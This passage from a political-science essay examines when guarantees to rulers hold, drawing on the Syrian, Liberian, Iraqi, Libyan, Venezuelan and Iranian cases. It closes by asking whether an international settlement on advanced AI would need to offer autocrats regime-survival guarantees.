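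The Security Council resolution that followed called for talks on "a transitional governing body exercising full executive powers" (Al-Monitor, 2013). Such a body would have taken over Assad's powers, but it could be formed only by mutual consent, so his government could block it. The closest thing to an assurance came from Obama, who told the UN that week that he would not use military force to depose Assad, as Firstpost's *Syria's Assad says he doesn't rule out US attack* reported. Like his remark about Iran in the same speech, this did not bind his successors.

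The disarmament went quickly for a country at war. In June 2014 ships took away the last 8 percent of the declared stockpile, according to CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says*. An American vessel destroyed some of the chemicals at sea. Fox News' *Waste from destruction at sea of Syrian chemical weapons* gives the declared total as 1,328 metric tons. A contractor in Texas disposed of the final 75 cylinders in January 2016.

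But Assad had not declared everything. His forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States responded to each attack with limited air strikes. After his fall, the new government let inspectors search properly. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May 2026 they knew of more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared, and had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some were of the type used at Ghouta. In September Syria destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

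### Whether the deal kept Assad in power

The attack that Assad avoided might not have threatened his rule. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, had promised that it would be "unbelievably small", and the strikes of 2017 and 2018 did Assad little lasting harm. But two years earlier he had watched the intervention in Libya grow from protecting civilians into regime change. He took the danger seriously enough to surrender weapons that his government had until recently denied having.

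The deal also meant that governments that wanted Assad gone needed him to stay until the ships had left, because the framework gave the Syrian government primary responsibility for the disarmament mission's safety. Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, warned that the plan was "not a license to kill with conventional weapons", but the plan did nothing to stop Assad from using them, and the civil war went on.

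By 2015 Assad was losing the civil war, but the Russian air force and Iranian-backed militias rescued him. In late 2024, when Russia was tied down in Ukraine and Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the rebels took Damascus in under two weeks. His survival depended much more on the strength of his patrons than on the 2013 deal. The deal postponed the threat of an air campaign and may have given Russia time to intervene, but it is uncertain whether he would have fallen without it.

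### Charles Taylor and Saddam Hussein

Assad's last protection was personal refuge with a patron. Other rulers have been offered exile as part of a bargain, and the best-known of these promises was kept for less than three years.

Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, had backed rebels in Sierra Leone notorious for cutting off people's hands. In June 2003 a UN-backed court for Sierra Leone made public its charges against him, as other rebels closed in on his capital. He resigned in August and moved to Nigeria, whose president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had announced that he would not turn him over to an international court. Liberia's warring factions signed a peace agreement a week later.

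Western governments, including some that had helped arrange Taylor's exile, then demanded that Nigeria give him up. President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until he did so, as Krcmaric (2014) recounts in an early draft of *The Price of Justice*. Liberia's newly elected president also asked for Taylor, and Nigeria handed him over in March 2006. The court convicted him in 2012 and sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

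Krcmaric, a political scientist, concludes from this that a ruler who still commands an army is very hard to arrest, but that a former ruler has almost nothing to give his host, so even mild pressure on the host can be enough to secure his arrest. In terms of the guarantor's condition, G ≤ C + R, Nigeria had an unarmed guest (C near zero), a small penalty for breaking its word to a widely disliked man (R), and something to gain from Washington (G).

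Saddam Hussein got a much worse offer. In January 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, said he would recommend letting Iraq's leaders and their families find haven abroad if that would avoid a war. In February Spain's prime minister asked Bush whether exile would come with any guarantee, and Bush said it would not, according to a Spanish record that the newspaper *El País* published in 2007. On 1 March the United Arab Emirates proposed to an Arab summit that Iraq's leaders leave within two weeks in exchange for immunity. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. He named no host and offered no immunity, and he asked the Iraqi army to let foreign troops in peacefully.

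If Saddam had left, he would therefore have lost his regime and been at the mercy of whichever government took him in. He stayed, apparently doubting that the Americans would go all the way to Baghdad. They captured him that December, and an Iraqi court had him hanged three years later. Exile would probably have been the better choice, but Bush's March offer was closer to an ultimatum than to a personal guarantee.

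### How prosecution changed the choice

Exile used to be a fairly reliable way for dictators to retire. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) lists the destinations of every dictator who went into exile after 1946. They went to 52 countries, most often the United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France. Dictators from developing countries very often went to the former colonial power, and they tended to avoid democracies other than powerful allies. The United States flew Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii in 1986, and Idi Amin, whose rule killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, ended up in a villa in Saudi Arabia.

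In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. For each year from 1960 to 2010, Krcmaric recorded whether each of the world's rulers fled abroad. He called a ruler "culpable" from the year in which state forces began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. He then compared culpable rulers with others before and after Pinochet's arrest, controlling for the intensity of any civil war, attempted revolutions, democracy and closeness to the West. In a second test, he examined how long civil wars lasted.

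| Culpable rulers compared with others | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of going into exile in a given year | 0.93 times (no clear difference) | 0.12 times |
| Rate at which their civil wars ended | 0.79 times (no clear difference) | 0.52 times |

The figures in the table are based on the coefficients in the 2014 draft, which found culpable rulers about seven times less likely to flee after 1998. The published version, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018), found them about six times less likely. Rulers with cleaner records kept leaving at much the same rate, so it is hard to attribute the change to a general decline in exile. To check that he was not just measuring the end of the Cold War, Krcmaric also limited the earlier period to 1989–1997, and still found no difference between the two groups before the 1998 arrest.

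The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Exile is rare, and within the draft's margin of error the odds could fall by anywhere from about a third to 98 percent.

The risk of being handed over to a court can keep a besieged ruler from accepting exile. Suppose he values victory at 100, death at −100 and safe exile at 20. He will leave unless he thinks his chance of winning is above 60 percent. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that his host hands him over and he goes to prison, which he values at −60. Exile is then worth −12, and he will fight on if he thinks his chance of winning is above 44 percent. The added risk therefore makes a ruler who sees his chances as even stay and fight when he would otherwise have left.

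The same fear may restrain rulers earlier. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), Krcmaric found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. This is the weaker of his results, because many other things also changed between the two periods.

Negotiators can still make a decent offer of exile. In January 2017 Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia, who had lost an election and refused to go, left for Equatorial Guinea as west African troops prepared to remove him. In a joint statement, the UN, the African Union and the west African bloc ECOWAS pledged to respect his "security and rights" and not to punish any African country that took him in. The second promise addressed what had happened to Taylor. It also helped that Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship outside the International Criminal Court (ICC). Assad has similar advantages in Russia,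 which is not a member of the court either. Russia has also sheltered other fallen rulers, including Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine, as Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition* notes.

### Venezuela: the president goes and the government stays

Nicolás Maduro had been under indictment on drug charges in New York since 2020. In August 2025 the United States raised its reward for his arrest to $50 million and began gathering warships in the Caribbean.

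People around Maduro were already discussing how he might leave office. The *Miami Herald* reported in October that his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, and her brother Jorge, who led the National Assembly, had proposed through Qatar that he step aside and she take over. She denied it. Venezuelan officials also suggested that Maduro leave after two or three years, but the White House refused.

On 21 November Maduro spoke to President Trump by phone. According to people interviewed by Reuters, he said he would leave if he and his family received a full amnesty, including an end to American sanctions and to the case against him at the ICC. He also wanted sanctions lifted from more than 100 officials, and Rodríguez in charge until new elections. Trump rejected most of this but gave him a week to leave with his family for a country of his choice. Maduro stayed past the deadline. Trump's secretary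 of state, Marco Rubio, later said that Maduro had turned down several very generous offers.

Trump could have granted some of Maduro's requests, since a president can pardon federal crimes and lift many sanctions. But a president can't close a case at the ICC, which the United States has never joined. The Security Council can ask the court to suspend a case, but only for a year at a time, which would have given Maduro little long-term security. With safe passage out of Caracas, he would still have been exposed to prosecution, as Taylor was when he went into exile in 2003.

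On 3 January 2026 American aircraft bombed targets around Caracas while special forces seized Maduro and his wife and flew them to New York. Cuba said 32 of its officers died in the attack. Two days later Maduro pleaded not guilty and told the judge he was still president. Rodríguez took the oath as acting president the same day.

Delcy Rodríguez at first demanded Maduro's return, then offered to cooperate. Trump warned that she would fare worse than Maduro if she didn't do what was right. By the end of January her government had begun releasing political prisoners, accepted American control over oil sales, and opened the oil industry to private companies. She had also met the director of the CIA. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, at first kept his post despite an American reward of $25 million for his arrest. Trump passed over María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, although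 her movement had published tallies showing that it won the 2024 presidential election.

### What rulers and their lieutenants learn

C, the cost of removing a ruler, can be far lower than the cost of removing his regime. Overthrowing the Venezuelan state might have meant occupying a country twice the size of Iraq, while seizing Maduro took one night. The raid would not have broken a promise to leave the regime in place, so a ruler in Maduro's position has reason to want a promise that covers him by name. He also has reason to worry about any deputy who could run the country on terms Washington likes.

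A ruler's lieutenants see the same events differently. In Venezuela, senior officials lost their leader but kept their offices, at least at first, by giving the Americans what they wanted. In Syria, Assad fled after telling almost none of his officials. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the new government was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the chemical programme. An official who compares the two cases would rather hand over his ruler than be abandoned by him. Washington has been trying to create the same kind of split between the ruler and his officials in Cuba.

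If a personal guarantee offered in exchange for a ruler's consent covers him alone, the generals and ministers it leaves out may try to stop him from accepting it. Maduro's request for the 100 officials was probably an attempt to deal with this. Adding names makes the deal easier to carry out at home but harder to defend abroad, because more people escape punishment.

### The argument over immunity

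The case for immunity is that when a ruler fights to the end, most of those who suffer are other people. Liberians got a peace agreement a week after Taylor left. If letting a guilty ruler live in comfortable exile ends a war six months early, the people who would have died in those months have a strong claim too, and a prosecutor who refuses the bargain is choosing on their behalf. The same argument applies to a ruler whose weapons threaten people far outside his country. Assad's flight is weaker evidence than it looks, because his army had already stopped fighting, but few people in Damascus can have wished he had stayed to defend the city.

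One objection to foreign governments promising immunity is that they waive a claim that belongs to the victims, usually without asking them. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that without justice for the victims "the peace in Syria will keep being fragile". Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue in *I'll Be Back?* that exiled rulers can destabilise the countries they left. During the Libyan war, Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) warned against assuming that things improve once a tyrant goes, though it directed this warning at people who wanted Gaddafi sent to The Hague as well as those who wanted him exiled.

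Much of the disagreement is about timing. Fear of prosecution discourages a ruler from committing atrocities, but once he has committed them, it also discourages him from leaving power. Krcmaric treats deterring atrocities and prolonging wars as linked effects of the same threat. Governments would like to threaten prosecution and then drop the threat once the killing has started, but a ruler who expects this has less to fear. The conflict between deterring crimes and getting a ruler to leave is mildest when he has a dangerous weapon but hasn't massacred anyone, because offering him safe exile wrongs few victims and courts have little reason to pursue him afterwards.

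The case is harder for a ruler like Taylor. Making him a promise and later breaking it brought west Africa peace in 2003 and then a trial, which was better for his victims than either an amnesty that was kept or a longer war. But this worked only because he believed Obasanjo, and Krcmaric's figures suggest that few rulers with his record would believe such a promise now.

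## What separates the promises that held from those that failed

Nigeria's promise to shelter Charles Taylor lasted less than three years, while the American pledge not to invade Cuba has lasted 64. The table compares these two promises with the other main bargains.

| Case | What the ruler's side gave up | Could it rebuild? | Whom the promise covered | Form | Who could punish a breach | How long it held | What ended it |
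|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet missiles on the island | Yes, Moscow could send them back | The country; from 1970 also its form of government | Letters, later a spoken confirmation | The Soviet Union, until 1991 | 64 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Ukraine, 1994 | The Soviet warheads on its soil | Only with a new warhead industry | The country | Signed memorandum | Nobody had a duty to | 19 years | Russia seized Crimea after a revolution in Kyiv |
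| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | Yes | The country | Signed framework promising later assurances | North Korea, by restarting its reactor | 8 years | A dispute over secret enrichment, under a new US president |
| Charles Taylor, 2003 | The presidency of Liberia | No | The man | Public promise by Nigeria's president | Nobody | Under 3 years | American pressure and a Liberian request |
| Libya, 2003 | Its nuclear programme and longer-range missiles | Barely, since the equipment left the country | The country, in Britain's letter | American statements; signed British letter in 2006 | Nobody | 7 years | An uprising and NATO air strikes |
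| Syria, 2013 | Its declared chemical weapons | In part, since it hid some | Assad's rule, against American force | Obama's remark at the UN | Russia | 11 years | Rebels took Damascus |
| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and two thirds of its installed centrifuges | Yes | Nobody; the promise concerned sanctions | Political agreement, endorsed by the Security Council | Iran, by enriching again | Under 3 years | A new US president withdrew |
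| Iran, 2026 | Nothing before the ceasefire collapsed | Yes | The country and its government | Signed memorandum | Iran, by closing the Strait of Hormuz | Under 2 weeks | A dispute over attacks on ships |

The column on how long each promise held is an imperfect measure of quality, because even a weak promise will last if nobody wants to break it. Obama's remark about Assad held for eleven years, but no American president in that time showed much wish to overthrow him by force. Under the guarantor's condition, G ≤ C + R, a promise is tested when the gain from removing a ruler (G) exceeds the cost of doing it (C), so that only the penalty for breaking the promise (R) can deter the guarantor. Something like this happened with Taylor in 2006, Qaddafi in 2011 and Ukraine in 2014, and all three promises failed.

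None of the cases in the table involves a government that clearly wanted to break its promise, could have done so with little loss, and kept it anyway. Cuba after 1991 comes closest, but an invasion would still have brought significant losses, and the United States had less to gain from one. The absence of such cases may partly reflect how historians find them, since a president who considers breaking a promise and quietly decides against it leaves few records compared with one who orders an air campaign.

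### Patrons and the ability to rebuild

The cases best support the explanation that promises hold when the ruler has a patron who can retaliate. Cuba and Syria had one, and the United States did not try to overthrow either government by force while the patron was strong. Libya, Ukraine and Taylor had none. This protection lasts only as long as the patron is strong enough to provide it, and Assad lost his when Russia was busy in Ukraine. But a patron isn't always necessary, since Cuba's government has outlived the Soviet Union by 35 years. We also can't tell from these cases which part of a patron's help matters more, such as the Soviet troops in Cuba or Moscow's ability to return the missiles there.

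Keeping the ability to rebuild a weapon did little to protect the bargains. Iran had most of its surplus centrifuges in storage in 2018, and Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal anyway. North Korea could restart its reactor, and the Bush administration still let the 1994 framework collapse. This ability mostly helps a ruler after a betrayal, by letting him recover what he gave up, which makes him more willing to sign.

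It also gives him something to bargain with. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) cites a 1975 American intelligence estimate which found that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had all used the possibility of building a bomb to seek more military help from Washington. Japan had used it to bargain for the return of Okinawa. Volpe argues that a state is in the best position to bargain when it first becomes able to make bomb material. After that, each technical step makes its threat stronger but its promise of restraint harder to believe. By June 2025, with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, Iran was well past that point.

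### Signatures, successors and uprisings

Libya is close to a controlled comparison of written and unwritten promises. Britain had signed a letter renouncing force against Libya's political independence, the United States had signed no such commitment, and both joined the same bombing campaign. An understanding with Cuba that was never formally completed has outlasted every signed text in the table. These cases are weak evidence that writing is useless, because rulers press hardest for a signature when they trust the other side least, so written promises may go to the cases most likely to fail.

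A change of government in the promising country explains some failures but not others. Every American president since Kennedy has kept the pledge not to invade Cuba. But Obasanjo broke his own promise when he handed over Taylor, and the ceasefire of June 2026 collapsed under the president who had signed it. Successors seem most likely to break a bargain when their party opposed it from the start. Republicans disliked the 1994 deal with North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran, and both ended under Republican presidents. Obama and Cameron inherited the Libyan bargain and had no such objection to it, but it hardly entered the American debate about intervening.

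Uprisings came shortly before the breaches in Libya and Ukraine. In Libya, the revolt gave Western governments a reason to attack and an army on the ground. In Ukraine, it removed a president friendly to Moscow and left a new government too weak to defend Crimea. An uprising can raise G and lower C within weeks, which few other events do. But Trump left the Iran deal without an uprising there, and the American pledge not to invade Cuba has never been tested by a revolt on the scale of Libya's.

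In 2011 Qaddafi had no patron and no way to rebuild his weapons program, and he faced new leaders in London and Washington and a revolt at home. Any of these might have been enough to make the promise fail, and this case alone can't show which of them mattered. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and a table of eight bargains can include at most eight of those combinations.

### What makes an assurance believable

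A survey experiment can vary one condition at a time. For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked a representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to advise their government in an imaginary crisis. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and says it wants peaceful relations afterwards. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, others that the United States did. Respondents also read either that China had honoured an agreement with Vietnam about other islands or that it had later made further demands on Vietnam.

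On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority lowered respondents' belief in China's assurance by about 0.2 points and raised their belief in its threat by about 0.4. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.35 points without noticeably lowering belief in the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand. The effect of restraint did not clearly depend on how strong China was.

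Overall, superiority still helped China get its way, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Respondents were unsure at first whether China would carry out the threat, so more power could help convince them. Cebul and colleagues expect superiority to hurt more than it helps where a threat is already believable. American threats against a small country usually are, so more American bombers may do little except make the assurance harder to believe. The effects were modest. China's record alone explained about 2 percent of the variation in how far people believed the assurance, and its power explained less than 1 percent. The respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, unlike a ruler, who may die after misjudging an assurance.

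In the scenario where China broke its agreement with Vietnam, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression rather than the broken promise. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive future military build-up by either China or Japan. Half were also told that the build-up went against the country's earlier commitment to peace. Being told this cut the share of respondents likely to believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points for China. For Japan, an American ally, the share fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance. Respondents did not become clearly less willing to work with either government.

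If other publics judge the same way, a broken promise damages a government's reputation mostly among its rivals. Rivals may refuse later bargains, but they often have few other ways to punish it. Its friends could punish it more severely but are more willing to forgive.

Voters at home may not punish a broken promise either. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) found in an experiment that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. Takei and a colleague repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find the same penalty. Neither version involved a promise to a hated dictator, and voters seem even less likely to punish a president for breaking one.

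### Iraq and South Africa

Saddam Hussein's recordings of meetings with his advisers, which American forces captured in 2003, are some of the best evidence of how a ruler weighs an assurance. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council tied the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament. Saddam secretly destroyed his chemical and biological weapons and admitted mainly to what he thought the inspectors already knew. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that the Americans had given nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread".

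Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* recounts how Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew many of the weapons secrets, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq rushed to reveal whatever he might tell, and steered inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamil's chicken farm. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time it made Western governments more suspicious, because it persuaded them that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

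In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in August 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors. Congress made his removal official American policy that October. The United States invaded in 2003, more than a decade after he destroyed the weapons.

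Pauly divides the Iraqi case into eight periods and rates the credibility of threats and assurances in each. He rates the assurance low in all four periods when Iraq made no concession, and medium or high in three of the four when it did. The exception is 2002, when Iraq readmitted inspectors under a growing threat of war. The pattern supports his theory, but he assigned the ratings himself, knowing how each period had ended. The recordings are stronger evidence because Saddam was not speaking for a foreign audience.

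In South Africa, the demand for nuclear restraint had become mixed up with the demand to end apartheid, the country's system of racial rule. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, the United States showed the South Africans satellite evidence in 1977 of a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and threatened serious consequences. The government promised not to test, then built six bombs. Its officials had concluded that sanctions would continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about nuclear weapons. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." In 1986 Congress made the two demands harder to separate by putting them into one law.

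South Africa began dismantling its bombs in 1989 and remains the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and destroyed all of it. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South Africa had intervened in a civil war, and the Soviet threat was fading. President F. W. de Klerk also expected white rule to end, and his government would rather destroy the weapons than leave them to Nelson Mandela's party. No foreign promise to the regime explains the decision, and Pauly himself credits the end of apartheid more than any assurance. The case therefore offers little guidance for bargaining with a ruler who wants to stay in power.

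The United States has been slower to lift sanctions than to impose them in other cases too. Between 2009 and 2019, the Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Pauly expects a promise to lift sanctions to be harder to make convincing than a promise not to attack, because lifting sanctions requires a government to act, often against opposition in Congress, rather than only hold back.

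### The rulers who need promises most

The rulers who receive these promises are not a random sample. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that personalist dictators, who dominate their party, army and security services, are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons. One reason is that the weapons protect the ruler from foreign intervention. A stronger army could also protect him, but its officers might overthrow him, whereas a nuclear programme entrusts its secrets to scientists, who are less of a threat. He also has few colleagues who can object to the expense.

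Personalist governments pursued nuclear weapons more often than other governments between 1946 and 2009, according to a draft by Way and Weeks (2012) that uses two sets of dates for nuclear programmes. With one set, personalist governments were pursuing the bomb in 5.4 percent of their years in power, compared with 2.7 percent for other governments. With the other, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent. In one statistical model, personalist governments were about two and a half times as likely as others to start a programme in any given year, though the two data sets contained only 17 and 15 starts.

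Way and Weeks note that personalist dictators often abuse their people and attack their neighbours, which makes them tempting targets for intervention. A promise to such a ruler is therefore more likely to fail than one to another kind of leader, even if both promises have the same wording, form and government behind them. This complicates comparisons between Qaddafi and, say, Ukraine's presidents. The study covers who seeks weapons, so it can't show whether a guarantee would persuade anyone to give them up.

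### Whether one broken promise spoils the next

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington research institute CNAS, that the United States punished Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran even after they had limited their weapons programmes. In his view, each case made the next American offer of sanctions relief harder to believe. He proposed giving Congress an early say in such deals, granting relief promptly, and putting weapons ahead of other disputes.

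Iran is the main counterexample. Its leaders had watched Qaddafi fall in 2011 and still signed the 2015 deal. Pauly concludes from this that a government can overcome a reputation for breaking its word. North Korean officials, by contrast, cite Libya constantly. In May 2018 the ruling party's newspaper told domestic readers that compromising with imperialists was "essentially a death sentence".

The earlier formula for the value of office suggests how both rulers could have learned the same thing from Libya and acted differently. Suppose that a ruler who disarms faces a yearly removal risk of 5 percent if the promise is good, which makes office worth 1,026 to him, and 15 percent if it is worthless, which makes office worth 519. If sanctions and threats would put his risk at 10 percent without a deal, refusing is worth 690, and he should sign if he is more than about 34 percent sure that the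 promise is good. If working weapons would keep his risk at 6 percent without a deal, refusing is worth 935, and he should sign only if he is more than about 82 percent sure. If Libya's fate then cuts each ruler's confidence in the promise from 85 percent to 65, the ruler under sanctions still signs, but the one with working weapons no longer does.

The numbers are invented, but the situations resemble Iran's in 2015 and North Korea's in 2018. On this account, a broken promise makes every later promise less believable, but it prevents a bargain only when the ruler was already close to refusing. The survey experiments also fit this account, since a bad record lowered people's trust without eliminating it.

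North Korea's statements may still be excuses, and historians have no recordings from Pyongyang like the ones from Baghdad to check them against. But Iraq's private complaints largely matched its public ones, so it would be a mistake to dismiss such statements just because they are convenient. Researchers may also underestimate Libya's effect, because they mostly study signed bargains, and the rulers whom Libya discouraged most may never have opened talks.

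A ruler's own experience seems to matter more than another ruler's fate. Iran did not insist on a guarantee against American withdrawal in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's overthrow in Libya, but it did in 2021, after the United States had broken a promise to Iran itself. In June 2026 Iran still signed a memorandum with the president who had left the earlier deal and twice gone to war with Iran, though it kept its enriched uranium at home while it waited to see what he would do.

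## Whether an AI settlement has to pay rulers

The nuclear bargains offered fairly ordinary rewards. Qaddafi got trade and diplomatic recognition, and Iran got back part of its own frozen money. A settlement on advanced AI, in which the leading countries agreed to limit what they build or how they use it, might have far more to share, because AI could make the world enormously richer. If every country stood to gain that much by cooperating, perhaps no ruler would need an extra reward.

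### A thousand times more to share

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, imagined humanity with a thousand times its present resources. He argued that fighting over them would make little sense, because cooperation would be a safer way to end up better off. The title combines "utopia" with the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

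Drexler set out the reasoning in a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. When two rivals divide a fixed stock of resources, whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to take nearly all of it. He then supposes that the stock grows a thousandfold and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. A party that goes from today's holdings to half of the new total doubles its wealth about ten times. Increasing its share to 90 percent would add less than one more doubling, and trying for it would risk a conflict that could destroy the whole gain.

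An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each side holds half of today's stock, and a side that tries to seize more and fails is left with only its current holding. Trying to seize 90 percent of the future stock is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 41 percent when the stock is about to grow by half, or above 92 percent when it is about to grow a thousandfold.

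The result depends heavily on how much the loser would be left with. If the loser would still get a tenth of the enlarged stock, the threshold is 73 percent however much the stock grows, because the growth benefits both winner and loser. A larger stock therefore discourages fighting mainly when fighting would destroy it.

Drexler adds that the parties have to understand the coming growth in advance and treat it as a single decision, a condition negotiators may find hard to meet. If they bargain year by year over modest gains, each round looks more like the case in which the stock grows by half, and the temptation to grab comes back each time.

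### Why a ruler may not want the money

Drexler considers settlements between people, companies or states, but a state's ruler signs on its behalf, and he already lives about as well as money allows. Drexler argues that cooperation is easier because some desires can be satisfied, and a party that has enough has less reason to fight for more. But a ruler who has enough is also hard to persuade with more wealth. Doubling his country's wealth might barely change his own life, even if it transformed the lives of most of its people.

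A ruler could lose power, and economic growth can't give everyone more power over others the way it can give everyone a bigger house, because one person can give orders only if others take them. Drexler thinks vast growth could make large inequalities of wealth tolerable, because even the poorest would live well, but he concedes that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic".

AI might still produce something a ruler cannot buy today. An autocrat in his seventies might give up a lot for medicine that added twenty healthy years to his life. The medicine would be an unusually effective inducement, but only if he could not get it without signing the settlement.

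### What democracies have proposed to offer

In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan for using AI's benefits to end the competition between democracies and autocracies. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, expand quickly and deny authoritarian governments key inputs such as advanced chips. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a growing group of countries the benefits of powerful AI ("the carrot") in return for supporting its strategy for promoting democracy. Autocracies would stop competing, and democracies would then use AI to defeat their censorship.

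Amodei's plan offers an autocrat's country a great deal but makes the autocrat himself more likely to lose office. Litwak thought the rulers of Iran and North Korea resisted Western economic integration because they suspected it would have this effect, and Amodei states the effect as a goal. The plan therefore depends on coercion. A ruler would accept because the coalition had become too strong to resist, and Pauly's assurance dilemma would apply in full, since the ruler would have no reason to think that giving way made him safer.

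In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* put more weight on containing autocracies. He called for a complete stop to sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and thought this might be the most important single step available. He argued that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that those are probably the years that matter. He also wanted AI to help democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He said he was sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, and made one exception, for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

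Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, regardless of its ethics. He notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the strategy an "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Leaders in Beijing will presumably take the private names as accurate.

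Some friendlier proposals would have Washington offer foreign governments economic aid, supervised access to its best models, or security assurances in exchange for steps such as keeping AI weapons from spreading. But a security assurance would not help a ruler who fears that his own people will use American models to organise against him.

### The ruler's choice in numbers

The earlier formula for the value of office, V = b / (1 − d·s), gives a rough idea of when a ruler would sign. Here b is his private benefits from a year in office, s is his chance of keeping office for another year, and d is the discount factor, again 0.95. Suppose a settlement would raise his private benefits from 100 a year to 115. His country might gain much more than 15 percent, but most of that would go to other people.

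| The ruler's situation | Yearly benefits | Removal risk | Value of office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and the AI race does not endanger him | 100 | 2% | 1,449 |
| Refuses, and the AI race endangers him | 100 | 4% | 1,136 |
| Accepts without a guarantee | 115 | 5% | 1,179 |
| Accepts with a guarantee that works | 115 | 3% | 1,465 |

Signing might raise the ruler's removal risk because foreign inspectors would visit data centres that his security services also use. A limit on AI might also deny him the best tools for finding plotters, and foreign models might reach his people along with the new wealth. The three points added to his risk are illustrative, and someone who thinks he could manage these dangers would choose a smaller number.

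If the race does not endanger the ruler, he refuses a settlement without a guarantee, because accepting would make office worth 1,179 to him instead of 1,449. A guarantee that holds his removal risk at 3 percent is just enough to make him accept. If the race itself puts that risk at 4 percent, refusing is worth only 1,136, so he accepts without a guarantee, even though the settlement leaves his risk at 5 percent. He would do the same whenever he thought the race put his risk above about 3.7 percent.

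### The argument for a guarantee

If the ruler does not fear the race, someone has to lower the risk that the settlement creates for him or pay him to bear it. At a 5 percent risk of removal, he needs about 141 a year, 26 more than the settlement gives him. If he personally collects 5 percent of whatever his country receives, the national treasury would have to receive more than 500 for him to get the missing 26. A regime-survival guarantee looks much cheaper. If he walks away from the settlement, everyone whom unrestrained AI might harm bears the risk, including people in countries that had no part in the talks.

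Opponents can answer that the comparison with Libya is misleading, because an AI settlement need not disarm anyone. Qaddafi gave up the programme he hoped would one day protect him. China would keep its nuclear weapons and its army whatever it agreed about data centres, so removing its leaders by force would remain extremely dangerous. On this view, the three added points are far too many, and Xi Jinping does not need a promise against invasion because nobody is going to attempt one.

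The answer is good as long as nuclear weapons still deter. Amodei is not sure that they would deter a country with much more powerful AI, which might locate missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. If he is right, a nuclear power that fell far behind in AI would lose part of its deterrent, and its leaders would have reason to ask for protection. They would have less reason to ask if an agreement kept the two sides roughly level in AI.

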